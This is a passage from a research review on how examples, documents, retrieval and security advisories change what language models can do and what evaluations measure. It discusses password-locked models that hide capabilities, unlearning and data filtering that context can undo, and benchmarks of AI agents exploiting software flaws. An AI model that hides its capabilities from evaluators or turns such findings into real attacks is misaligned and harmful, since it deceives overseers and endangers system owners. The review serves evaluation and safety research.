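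However, models do not reliably extract good lessons from past attempts. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three automatic methods in which a model studies past attempts at a task and writes reusable advice. They used three models of about 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The best automatic method significantly beat both a plain step-by-step instruction and three solved examples in only five of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were smaller where the model had made many different kinds of mistake, and some of the gains came from following the required format more closely. Procedures that people have written and tested may work better, and researchers have measured those separately.

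### Why a correct example can hurt

Correct worked examples can raise one model's performance and lower a similar model's. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the three models they tested three randomly chosen, successful solutions to mathematics problems. Gemma 4's score rose from 67.7% to 77.9%, while Qwen3's fell from 83.2% to 79.8% and Ministral 3's fell from 87.5% to 68.1%.

Worked examples may lower performance when they don't match the question. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, studied this by changing examples while keeping them correct. In a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, they added a negation to sentences of praise and changed the labels from positive to negative. For example, a reviewer who "can say" that a film is wonderful became one who can't. They did not change the questions.

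When all 32 examples had this altered form, Llama 2 7B fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, not far above guessing, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. As a control, Qiu and colleagues replaced examples with irrelevant facts, such as the sun rising in the east. This lowered performance much less, so the altered examples were actively misleading the models. A model that sees repeated reversals probably starts to treat reversal as part of the task.

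The position of the altered examples also affected the score. When 28 of the 32 examples were altered, Llama 2 7B scored 72.9% with the altered ones scattered at random and 58.1% with them placed last, next to the question.

Larger and newer models did much better, and the biggest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models were almost unaffected in the film test. Qiu and colleagues also tried hard logic puzzles, adding distracting facts to the examples and shuffling their order. With all eight examples altered, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while Qwen 3.5 27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Unaltered examples did not always help either. Gemma 4 31B scored 87.3% on these puzzles with no examples and 85.9% with eight unaltered ones.

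If evaluators use harmless substitutes for sensitive records, they may measure a drop in performance that a user would not see. A user's solved cases come from the user's own work, and many will resemble the next problem. Cases that an evaluator has written or borrowed may be correct but still differ from the test question in a way that misleads the model.

Prompt length is another possible cause. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) examined this with 12 open-weight models, 10 of which gave usable answers. Examples added 24 points on average when the models sorted Ukrainian news by topic, but only 3.4 points when they predicted the outcome of Ukrainian court cases.

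Both averages need careful interpretation. Mistral 7B went from 6.9% to 54.4% on the news task. Random guessing among the seven topics would give about 14%, so the lower score probably reflects answers in the wrong form. In the court task, Ovcharov cut each example to 300 characters so that the prompts would fit the smaller models. The full decisions typically run from 5,000 to 30,000 characters, and a lawyer would paste in the whole text. The 3.4 points may mostly reflect how little of each case the models saw.

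Llama 3.3 70B did worse with examples on both tasks. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured how far the model's internal state moved. Length alone accounted for 79% of the movement in Llama. Across the ten models, those that responded more to the content of the examples gained more from them. When Ovcharov blocked Llama's attention to the examples, its accuracy on the news task rose to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% it reached without examples.

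The control is a good idea, but the evidence from it is weak. Llama's losses were 2.5 points and 1 point, or about five news items and two court cases, and neither is statistically significant. Ovcharov also ran Llama in a compressed form, which might have caused the losses.

In some vision-language models, which read images as well as text, accuracy drops as soon as the user adds one example, a pattern called *in-context collapse*. In three small models of this kind, the first example caused 86 to 100% of the total loss in accuracy, according to *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026). Two SmolVLM models lost almost nothing with the first example and then declined gradually as more of their answers came out malformed. A user who notices a sudden drop can delete the example. An evaluator who reports only the average over several numbers of examples could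 miss that the model performed best without any examples.

### Examples that bring out unused information

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that demonstrations improved performance where earlier researchers had reported failure. In their main task, the researchers arrange the names of fruits on a grid that the model does not see, and show it a random walk in which each step moves to a neighbouring fruit. The model must then say which fruit lies two steps to the right of a given fruit. Each demonstration uses a new arrangement of fruits, so the model cannot copy an answer from it.

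Nine models from seven families did better with demonstrations. To find out why, Matsutani and colleagues trained a simple decoder to read the map of the grid from the internal activity of several of the models. The decoder worked about equally well with and without demonstrations, which means the models had already worked out the map. But erasing the map from the models' internal activity harmed their answers more when the prompt contained demonstrations. The demonstrations had apparently led the models to use information they already had, so the low score without demonstrations was a false negative.

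Matsutani and colleagues note that part of the gain came from shortcuts the models learned, such as ruling out some of the possible answers. They found gains in the board game Othello, in web browsing tasks and in ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a model infers a rule from coloured grids. For ARC-AGI they counted correct squares because the models solved few puzzles completely. By that measure, copying the input grid unchanged scores 51% on the first version and 57% on the second, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model solved more puzzles.

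These 2026 experiments give little evidence about frontier models. Qiu and colleagues and Ovcharov used only open-weight models, and Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with small ones. Matsutani and colleagues also tried the map task on closed models, but their decoding and erasure experiments used open-weight ones. The film and logic tests suggest that the harm shrinks as models get better. The AIME results suggest the opposite for reasoning models, though those models were small and are now more than a year old. A developer could easily test whether examples help or harm its own model by repeating an existing evaluation with a few solved cases in the prompt.

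### A capability hidden on purpose

When examples fail to raise a score, evaluators usually cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or the examples failed to bring it out. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoids this problem by using models trained to hide a capability unless given a password. The researchers tried to recover the capability without the password. Because they knew what each model could do with the password, they could tell how much an elicitation method had missed.

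One kind of lock was ordinary training that made the model perform badly unless the password was present. The other was a new method based on circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. This second lock was harder to undo.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques, which include few-shot prompting, recovered the actual capability behind both locks, but steering, which directly alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. Coding ability was harder to recover. In models with the new lock, only fine-tuning, which trains the weights further, recovered it. Combining techniques generally helped, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

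A developer should therefore be slow to trust a cybersecurity test in which prompting does not raise the model's score, if the test requires working code. The same method might have recovered everything on a quiz about the same subject. But this limit of prompting is less alarming for user-supplied examples than for elicitation in general, because someone who can only type into a closed model cannot fine-tune it and has little use for a capability that no prompt can reach. Such a capability matters much more if the developer releases the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. The locks were also artificial, and nobody knows whether capabilities that go unnoticed in ordinary training are as hard to reach.

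## Documents that supply knowledge the model lacks

The locked models still had the hidden capability in their weights, but a model that never learned a fact needs a document that contains it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on this. The researchers, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, were mainly interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A little extra training usually undoes the methods that suppress dangerous knowledge in such models, so the researchers wanted to know whether a model would stay ignorant if it had never seen the knowledge at all.

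### Training a model without the facts

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model trained on everything. For the others, a filter first removed documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The strict filter removed 8 or 9% of the documents, rejecting any that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck the documents rejected from the last stage of training, and restored about half of them.

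To find out what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% right, whereas random guessing should get 25%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each option separately, without seeing the others.

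| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options shown together | WMDP-Bio, options rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Gentler filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated the options separately, while their general ability hardly changed. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the drop. O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model extra training on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice items, and both gained about two points, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Even with 16 solved questions in the prompt, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, as one would expect if they lacked the facts.

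### The same questions with the page in view

O'Brien and colleagues then took the abstracts of 1,000 papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove. For each abstract, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a four-option question that the abstract answered. The models took the test closed-book and also open-book, with the relevant abstract supplied for each question.

The published chart gives no figures, but its bars show that the filtered model scored close to chance closed-book and much better open-book, where it almost matched the unfiltered model. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the same work, suggests that a small difference remained because a model may do best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

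An evaluator who ran only the closed-book test would reasonably have called the filtered model safe, because it scored near chance on the dangerous subject and normally on everything else. More elicitation would not have changed that verdict. Fine-tuning recovered the hidden coding ability of the locked models, but the filtered models remained below the unfiltered one even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. The evaluator would have judged the knowledge in the weights correctly but missed what a person could get from the model by putting the right paper in the prompt.

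The problem is likely to grow if more developers filter their training data. By 2025, several large companies had said they did this, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none had explained in any detail what it removed or how well the removal worked. The more thoroughly a developer filters, the less evaluators can learn from a closed-book score about what the model can do for a user who has the documents.

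The experiment has considerable limits. The models were weak even for their size. On the WMDP-Bio questions left after the 405 were dropped, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6%, against about 43% for the unfiltered model. According to EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, models in the series often repeat themselves and do not follow instructions. The open-book test was also about as easy as such a test can be. The prompt contained the right answer twice, in the abstract and among the options, and included no irrelevant or conflicting text to mislead the model.

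The difficulty of the questions is less certain. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but they instructed Claude to write challenging, PhD-level questions that would take deep understanding and solid background knowledge even with the paper open. Most were probably easy, since a weak model could answer them from the abstract.

Carrying out a project takes much more than answering a question about an abstract. It requires many such answers in the right order, and someone has to judge which of them apply to the available equipment and materials and notice when a step has failed.

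### Removing knowledge and putting it back

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had argued a year earlier, in *UnUnlearning* (2024), that something like this would happen. Developers were becoming interested in unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, as a way to stop models from helping with weapons. The researchers argued that even complete unlearning cannot do this alone if the model is good at learning from its context.

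One example is a developer who wants a model that cannot reason about tigers. The developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger but leaves the concepts of "cat", "big" and "striped". If a user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove "big" and "striped", but the model needs those concepts to recognise zebras, which it is supposed to be able to do.

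In symbols, let *M* be the original model, *M*′ the model after unlearning, and *X* the removed knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues claim that a user can find a context for which

*M*′(context + *X*) ≈ *M*(*X*)

so that the altered model, reading the knowledge, responds as the original did from memory. Perfect unlearning would leave a model that behaves as if it had never trained on *X*. The filtered models come close to that ideal because they saw little of the material to begin with. Their open-book scores are therefore a fair test of the claim, which Shumailov and colleagues had made without an experiment, and they support it for simple facts.

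Supplying the missing information does not restore performance after every method of removal. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that leading unlearning methods often stop a model from using the removed information even when the prompt contains the correct answer. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same effect in filtered models that were also trained with circuit-breaking, which did badly on the open-book test. These methods seem to damage a model's ability to process the subject at all, whereas filtering only leaves out the facts.

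Whether this effect is desirable depends on the purpose. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* treats it as a defect, because a user with a legitimate document needs the model to read it, and proposes altered methods that preserve the model's ability to use such documents. A developer worried about weapons may welcome the same effect as a second layer of protection, though O'Brien and colleagues found that this protection is fragile in models that anyone can retrain.

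A closed-book test may not show evaluators whether a model can use documents that supply the knowledge it lacks. When the answer options were rated separately, the strictly filtered model scored 24.4% on WMDP-Bio, and the same model with a strengthened form of circuit-breaking scored 24.0%. Despite these similar scores, the filtered model could use the abstracts, while the version with circuit-breaking mostly could not.

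### Could the user simply read the document?

O'Brien and colleagues raise the main objection to their own open-book result in a footnote. Anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. Similarly, someone who must supply a paper before the model can answer could read the paper themselves.

This objection concerns what would have happened without the model, and it is strong when the text plainly states the answer. It may well be right about the 1,000 questions. If a non-expert with the abstract would find them trivial, that person doesn't need the model, and the large gain from context corresponds to almost no uplift. Scores for people given the same abstracts would show whether this is true. Similarly, a model that finds a temperature in a table or a part number in a manual may save the user a few minutes, but it doesn't let the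 user do anything new.

The objection gets weaker as the text gets harder to use. A technician with the service manual for an unfamiliar microscope may find the page on blurred images, which lists nine possible causes, but be unable to tell which one fits what she sees. Someone else may understand each of twenty papers on growing a certain crystal, yet miss that two of them together explain why his crystals keep cracking. A third person might have a clear procedure for a different machine and not know which settings to change. In each case, a model that can do the missing part adds help that the document alone doesn't provide. The same is often true for an entry in a public list of software flaws, which anyone can read but few people can do much with.

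The number of pages supplied also matters. Most people can read an abstract in a minute or two, but nobody can read ten thousand pages in an afternoon. A patient expert could in principle do the work without the model, so the uplift would be the time saved. For someone with a deadline or little patience, saving that time may make the difference between finishing the work and not.

A single open-book score measures context gain, not uplift, so it is not enough to answer the objection. Whether models can do the harder things with documents also matters, and the tests from 2026 had mixed results.

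### Learning a new system from a long text

*CL-bench* includes an invented legal system, which is a harder test than an abstract because the model has to decide cases under laws and precedents it has just read. Other contexts in the set contain the rules of a new game, the manual for a new product, or a body of experimental data. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens, and the longest is 65,000. About half of the tasks build on earlier ones, so the model has to keep applying the material correctly over several turns.

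The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. They did worst, at 11.8%, when they had to work out a law from experimental data or simulate a complicated environment. They did better when the text set out the rules and they only had to apply them. If that difference persists in newer models, giving a model a written procedure will help a user more than giving it raw results.

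Nearly all of GPT-5.1's 23.7% score was context gain, but its normalised gain was only about 0.23, even though the prompt contained everything it needed. Many failures came from models ignoring something in the text. The counterfactual objection is weaker here than with the abstracts, since few people could read an unfamiliar legal code once and decide cases under it. But a model that usually gets the cases wrong also provides little uplift.

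These scores are out of date because OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1. They may also understate how much real documents help, because some of the altered contexts contradict things models learned in training, such as a scientific definition or a historical event. A real laboratory manual mostly agrees with the rest of science, so a model can use its general knowledge to fill the gaps.

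Many documents also contain drawings, photographs or recorded demonstrations. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) has 102 tasks in which a model must learn a rule, procedure or pattern from visual or mixed material and apply it to a new image. The models tested in spring 2026 did poorly. Some errors came from misreading the images, some from failing to connect them to the rule, and some from poor reasoning afterwards. A developer that tests only with text could miss improvements that would matter to anyone working from diagrams.

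Laboratory protocols pose a further problem because scientists often change them. The tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* come from modifications that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. These tasks are closer to what a user needs than tasks that involve finding a planted error. A model that can repeat every line of a protocol may still fail to identify what to change when the sample or equipment is different. The user may not know either, so help with this step could count as uplift even when the protocol is public.

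### Finding the right passage

People with a large collection of documents rarely paste all of it into a prompt. They use retrieval, in which software picks out relevant passages and adds them to the context. A common method cuts the documents into chunks and has a model turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then turns the user's question into a vector too and selects the chunks that lie closest. Antony, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026), in *VILLA*, measure closeness with the cosine distance between the question vector **p** and a chunk vector **c**:

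*d*(**p**, **c**) = 1 − (**p** · **c**) / (‖**p**‖ ‖**c**‖)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If the passage with the answer is not among the closest, the model has to answer from memory, as in a closed-book test.

At least one developer has made retrieval part of a risk evaluation. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a model called CWM and includes LitQA2, a set of biology questions that typically require one particular paper. The evaluators first asked the questions with no added material, then gave each model a tool for searching a library that held all the papers in the set. Each model had to write its own queries, find the right paper and put together an answer. The tool raised scores dramatically, so testing only without it would have greatly understated what the models could answer. LitQA2 was also the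 only test in its group on which at least one model matched or beat human experts.

The search was easier than it would be for most users because the library was certain to contain the right paper. The questions were also multiple choice, which Antony and colleagues regard as a weakness of most such tests. The options put the correct answer in the prompt. Many tests also use a short, clean passage, such as a sentence or an abstract. A researcher who wants everything known about a protein has no list of options and may need details from deep inside a paper.

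Antony and colleagues had virologists collect 629 mutations in influenza A proteins from 239 papers. The models had to list the mutations for a given protein, without multiple-choice options. Some answered without documents, some received abstracts, and some received chunks of the full papers. A two-stage method, which used the abstracts to choose papers and then searched the full text of each one, did better than the simpler kinds of retrieval and three existing research tools.

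The papers were the same throughout, so the advantage came from how the software selected and delivered the passages. An evaluator who gives a model a good library and a poor search tool could easily see a small gain and attribute it to the model, while a user with better software gets much more from the same files. The test also shows how much the 1,000 questions left out by requiring only one abstract each.

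Laurent and colleagues set some tasks on DNA sequences in three versions, which helps show why a model fails. They paste the sequence into the prompt, supply it as a file, or leave the model to retrieve it. A model that succeeds with the pasted sequence but fails with retrieval has trouble finding the sequence, a problem that a user who already has the file will not face. If a model fails in all three versions, it probably lacks the skill to use the sequence, and better documents won't help it.

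O'Brien and colleagues also see a benefit in a model that knows little about a dangerous subject until it has the documents. A company could train such a model, keep the dual-use material in a separate library, and give access only to users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. But this protects only material that other users cannot find elsewhere, and many of the papers that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed are in public databases. The company would have to test the model both with and without those papers in the prompt.

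## Vulnerability descriptions, patches and hints in cyber tests

Cybersecurity researchers have run comparisons of this kind since at least 2024, because software flaws come with documents that an evaluator can easily add or remove. After someone reports a flaw, the developer releases a patch (a change to the code that fixes it), and a short description usually goes into a public list such as the US government's National Vulnerability Database. An evaluator can give a model the same task several times, adding one more of these documents each time, to measure the context gain directly.

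The documents an attacker could have about a flaw depend on timing. A flaw is a zero-day while its developer does not know about it, when there is usually no public information about it. It becomes a one-day once that information is public but some users have not yet installed the patch.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels of information for 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. At every level, the model has to write an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. Half of the programs have more than 387,000 lines of code, so finding the flawed code is a large part of the task.

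| Level | What the model gets | Closest real situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code | Looking for unknown flaws |
| 1 | The code and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long | Reading a public report that has no working example |
| 2 | The same, plus an error trace: the functions, files and line numbers involved in the crash | Reading a thorough report that gives the exact location |
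| 3 | The same, plus the patch and the repaired code | Attacking users who have not installed a new patch |

### Results from 2024 and 2025

An early comparison, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in real software, with access to a web browser and a terminal. When given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once in five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none even with the descriptions.

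A year later, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three GPT-4o agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. Given five attempts, the best agent in each condition scored 13% without the database description and 25% with it. These may be different agents, so the 12-point difference is not necessarily the gain of any one agent.

One of the three, AutoGPT, did worse with the description. The benchmark gave credit for any of eight kinds of damage, whichever flaw the agent used, and without a description AutoGPT sometimes found an easier flaw than the listed one. In a payroll program, for example, the login form was easier to attack than the page in the public description. An accurate document can therefore lower a score by directing the model to a flaw that is harder to exploit.

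CyberGym's scoring has the opposite bias. A model that crashes the program through a flaw other than the target gets no credit, although that flaw might be just as useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that still crashed the patched programs, and traced some of them to nine flaws that nobody had reported. CyberGym therefore understates what a model can find without a description, and overstates how much the description would help an attacker who will accept any flaw.

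Subject to that bias, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the CyberGym tasks with the code alone and on 9.4% with the description. Its success rate was higher still with the error trace, and with the patch. The description may have helped partly by reminding GPT-4.1 of flaws it had read about in training. On the 142 flaws made public after its training data ended, it solved five tasks without the description and eight with it, a gain of only about two percentage points. These numbers are too small to settle the question, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between old and new flaws.

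*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is based on 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards. With up to three attempts at each task, OpenAI's o3, working in the company's own coding tool, succeeded on 12.5% of tasks when it had to find a flaw itself and on 47.5% when it was given the details of a particular one. The researchers also tested intermediate amounts of information, such as naming only the general class of weakness, and found that performance rose as more information was provided.

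That pattern has exceptions besides AutoGPT. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares brief and detailed guidance on known flaws. Detailed guidance generally raised success rates, but some models succeeded with the brief version but failed with the detailed one. A few such reversals could be due to chance, but they are still a reason for evaluators to try a short document as well as a full one.

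### Why a hint helps with one task and not another

The clearest comparison on newer models is *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026), which tested six models on two stages of an attack. In the web stage, the model looks for 110 flaws in 15 web applications. In the network stage, it starts from an exposed machine and tries to take over others in one of eight simulated company networks. The networks contain 156 machines in total, 113 of which have no part in the intended attack.

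Each stage has three levels of information. For the web applications, the first level gives the model only the site's address, the second adds the page where each flaw lies, and the third adds the type of flaw. For the networks, the first level gives only the entry point, the second adds a map, and the third adds the known weaknesses of particular machines. The table gives average success rates over three attempts.

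| Model | Web: site address | Web: plus location | Web: plus type of flaw | Network: entry point | Network: plus map | Network: plus known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 32% | 33% | 32% | 33% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 21% | 24% | 15% | 11% | 30% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12% | 22% | 20% | 13% | 13% | 18% |
| GLM 5.1 | 8% | 15% | 15% | 11% | 11% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 15% | 21% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
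| Kimi 2.6 | 3% | 12% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 13% |

All six models gained from knowing where the web flaws were, and the type of flaw added much less for most of them. In the networks, the map was almost useless by itself, while the list of weaknesses helped every model. (The network figures for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 attempts in which it refused to continue.)

Single attempts would have been misleading. GPT-5.5's first-attempt score on the web tasks rose from 19.09% to 36.36% when it had the locations, then fell to 31.82% when it also had the types. The average over three attempts shows no such fall. On the network tasks, its first-attempt score was 31.71% without the map and 39.02% with it, a difference of only three successes, and the average hardly changed.

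The stages differ because, in most failures on the web tasks, the model never reached the flawed page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two steps from the front page but only 11% of those six steps away. A list of locations removes the need for this search. Once on the right page, a model can often work out the type of flaw by trial and error.

A model given a network map still has to work out which machines to attack, whereas the list of weaknesses identifies them. Most machines on the map had no useful weakness, and the models wasted many steps on them. Even after breaking into a machine that mattered, they often failed to search it for passwords and documents that would have given them access to the next one.

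A simple formula describes both cases. Let *f* be the chance that a model finds a flaw, and *e* the chance that it can exploit the flaw once it knows the location. Without help it succeeds with probability *f* × *e*, and with the location it succeeds with probability *e*. The context gain from the location is then:

*G* = *e* − *f* × *e* = *e* × (1 − *f*)

For GPT-5.5 on the web tasks, *e* was about 32% and the unaided score about 16%, so *f* was about one half. The formula also explains why the gain should first grow and then shrink as models improve. A model that cannot exploit anything gains nothing from being told where the vulnerability is, as was the case for the nine weaker models of 2024. A model that exploits well but searches badly gains the most, and one that finds nearly everything by itself gains little.

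Finding a flaw and exploiting it are not independent steps. Without the description, the GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues tested correctly identified five of the 15 flaws. At its success rate with the description, it would have exploited about four of those five, but it exploited only one. It took roughly the same number of actions with and without the description, so the search may have used up effort that it needed for the exploit. The description may also have helped by confirming that the agent was working on the right flaw.

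Tests of defensive work show a similar bottleneck. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and then repair the code. In another version, they received a triggering input and the crash log, and only had to make the repair. They were good at repairs, but difficulty finding and triggering the flaws kept their scores low on the full task.

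### What an attacker would really have

A gain from added material, however large, shows that the original test missed something about the deployed model only if an attacker could obtain that material. Attackers can easily obtain public advisories and released patches. They have long studied patches to learn which flaws the patches fix, and they can give a patch to a model as soon as it comes out. If a model scores much higher with the patch than without it, a test without the patch has understated what people can do with that model against anyone who is slow to update.

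Attackers would find most of the hints in AgentCyberRange much harder to get. Liu and colleagues planted 36 of the 110 web flaws themselves, and another 18 were zero-days, so no public document could have told an attacker which page to attack for these 54. The other 56 were public, although a public description does not always name the page. The score combines all 110 flaws, so it doesn't show how much of the doubling in GPT-5.5's success rate with hints would remain with only public information. The doubling therefore can't be read as performance in deployment that the evaluation missed.

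CyberGym's error traces are a less obvious case. The researchers produced each trace by running a reference input known to crash the program. An attacker who could do the same would already have the input that the model is supposed to write. Some bug reports include a trace without the input, so level 2 is possible, but it represents an unusually good report.

Even the realistic documents in these tests are often cleaner than real ones. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the descriptions from the developers' notes on each patch, and dropped flaws with uninformative notes. Zhang and colleagues observed that bug bounty reports are often unclear or incomplete, and had to work out missing steps before building their tasks. They also gave the models some details that an outsider would struggle to get. In one task, the model had to delete another customer's project and was given the project's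 identifier, which an attacker would normally need a separate flaw to discover. Zhu and colleagues used text from the public database, which makes their comparison more realistic in this respect.

An attacker with inside help might have information that the public doesn't. A former employee could easily have a network map, for instance. The map in AgentCyberRange barely improved performance, but it contained only addresses and connections. A company's real records might also list the software on each machine, which would make them more like the list of weaknesses that did help.

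Hints that only the test's author could write can still help diagnose why a model fails. If a model fails with the code alone but succeeds when told where the vulnerability is, search is its main obstacle. The developer should then expect the unaided score to rise quickly if the next model searches better, or if someone combines the current model with a good scanning tool. This potential rise is a reason for caution, and the developer should report it separately from what users can achieve today.

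The uplift from a model given an advisory depends on how far attackers would get with the advisory alone. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports. Zhu and colleagues spent 5 to 24 hours on each flaw, including setting up the software. Fang and colleagues assumed only 30 minutes of an expert's time when they estimated that GPT-4 was 2.8 times cheaper, so its cost advantage may be larger than that. If experts need most of a day, many less skilled people would presumably fail, and a model that turns the same advisory into a working exploit would give them considerable uplift. None of these benchmarks measured that uplift, because none had people attempt the tasks with the same documents and no model.

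### Tests with no room left

ExploitBench always gives models a short description of the flaw along with the patch, so it has no scores for models working without them (Lee and Brumley, *EXPLOITBENCH*, 2026). When the benchmark was published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had built a complete exploit for 18 of the 41 flaws, while the eight publicly available models had built none under the same conditions.

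*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a score of 100% in September, compared with 78.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score cannot improve, so the benchmark can no longer show whether Astra would benefit from a longer report, a working example or an expert's notes. Because of this ceiling effect, an evaluator who added more documents and saw no change could wrongly conclude that documents do not matter to this model. The result also does not show how much Astra needed the description and patch it already had, because OpenAI published no score without them.

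Because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%, or 11.5% when Sol ran into fewer limits. The new test counts only complete exploits, and some of its flaws may not allow one, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100%, and Astra's drop from 100% does not measure how much it had memorised. Scores probably still have room to rise, and OpenAI could rerun these 20 tasks with less or more information.

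Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2025, expecting that once models did well with full information, the versions with little information would become the useful ones for telling models apart. The security company Irregular reported a related pattern in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra and Sol differed little on short challenges, where both were already strong, but on long attack scenarios Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%.

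A public description probably matters less to Astra than it did to GPT-4. During the test on recent flaws, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had pointed out. OpenAI also had experts try the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Missing source code is less of an obstacle too. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt. By November, *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, described agents that find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human intervention. For the strongest models, then, an advisory may mostly save time and money. Nobody has published a test that would confirm this by having Astra or its successors attempt the same flaws with and without the public documents.

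Weaker models still have much room to improve on ExploitBench. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two open-weight models that had the description and patch but often stopped early. On 21 of the tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro completed 32.4% of the possible steps when the test ended as soon as the model stopped. It completed 53.3% when the researchers kept telling it to continue and had it summarise its work whenever the context became too long.

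Automatic reminders to submit partial work and keep going do not help every model. When Lee and Brumley added them, GPT-5.5 reached the middle stage of an exploit on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Gemini's runs also had about three times as many technical failures, which ended some runs early, so the reminders may not be the whole cause of its drop.

The summaries in Kang and colleagues' experiment are also documents added to the context, and in them the models often wrote that a step was impossible when they had only failed to achieve it. In runs with such a judgement, MiMo later achieved the step 13.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% in runs without one. This difference may simply reflect harder runs producing more pessimistic notes. But MiMo's score rose from 53.3% to 67.0% when the researchers had it record these judgements as unproven and start afresh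 from a summary whenever it kept stopping. An attacker's notes on failed attempts could contain the same mistake, and pasting them in might make a model give up on something it can do.

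## Written procedures that agents load for a task

A skill covers a whole class of tasks, unlike the notes that held MiMo back, which described one attempt at one flaw. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for working with PDF files. Its main file contains general instructions, a second file covers filling in forms, and a third holds reference material. The folder also has a short program that lists the fields in a form, which the agent can run without reading either the program or the PDF into its context.

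Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public standard for the format, an agent loads a skill in stages:

1. At the start, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context, at about 100 tokens each.
2. If a description seems to match the task, the agent reads that skill's main file, which should be under 5,000 tokens.
3. The agent opens the other files, or runs the programs, only when it needs them.

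A folder can therefore hold far more than would fit in the agent's context. But if the agent wrongly decides from the description that the folder isn't relevant, it never reads the rest.

In the earlier example of the failed DNA copying, the three solved cases were demonstrations, the enzyme's manual was a document that supplied a fact, and the expert's checklist could have been a skill. The model has to work out from a demonstration which parts of the solution apply to a new case, whereas a skill states the steps. These categories overlap because a skill can also include worked examples and reference tables.

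In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted 2,014,000 shared skills in the spring of 2026, though they removed duplicates only within each source. About 60% were a single file, and the average quality score was 6.2 out of 12. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 124,425 records from two sharing sites and had 37,596 left after keeping only complete skills in English with at least 100 downloads and removing duplicates.

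### The same task with and without a skill

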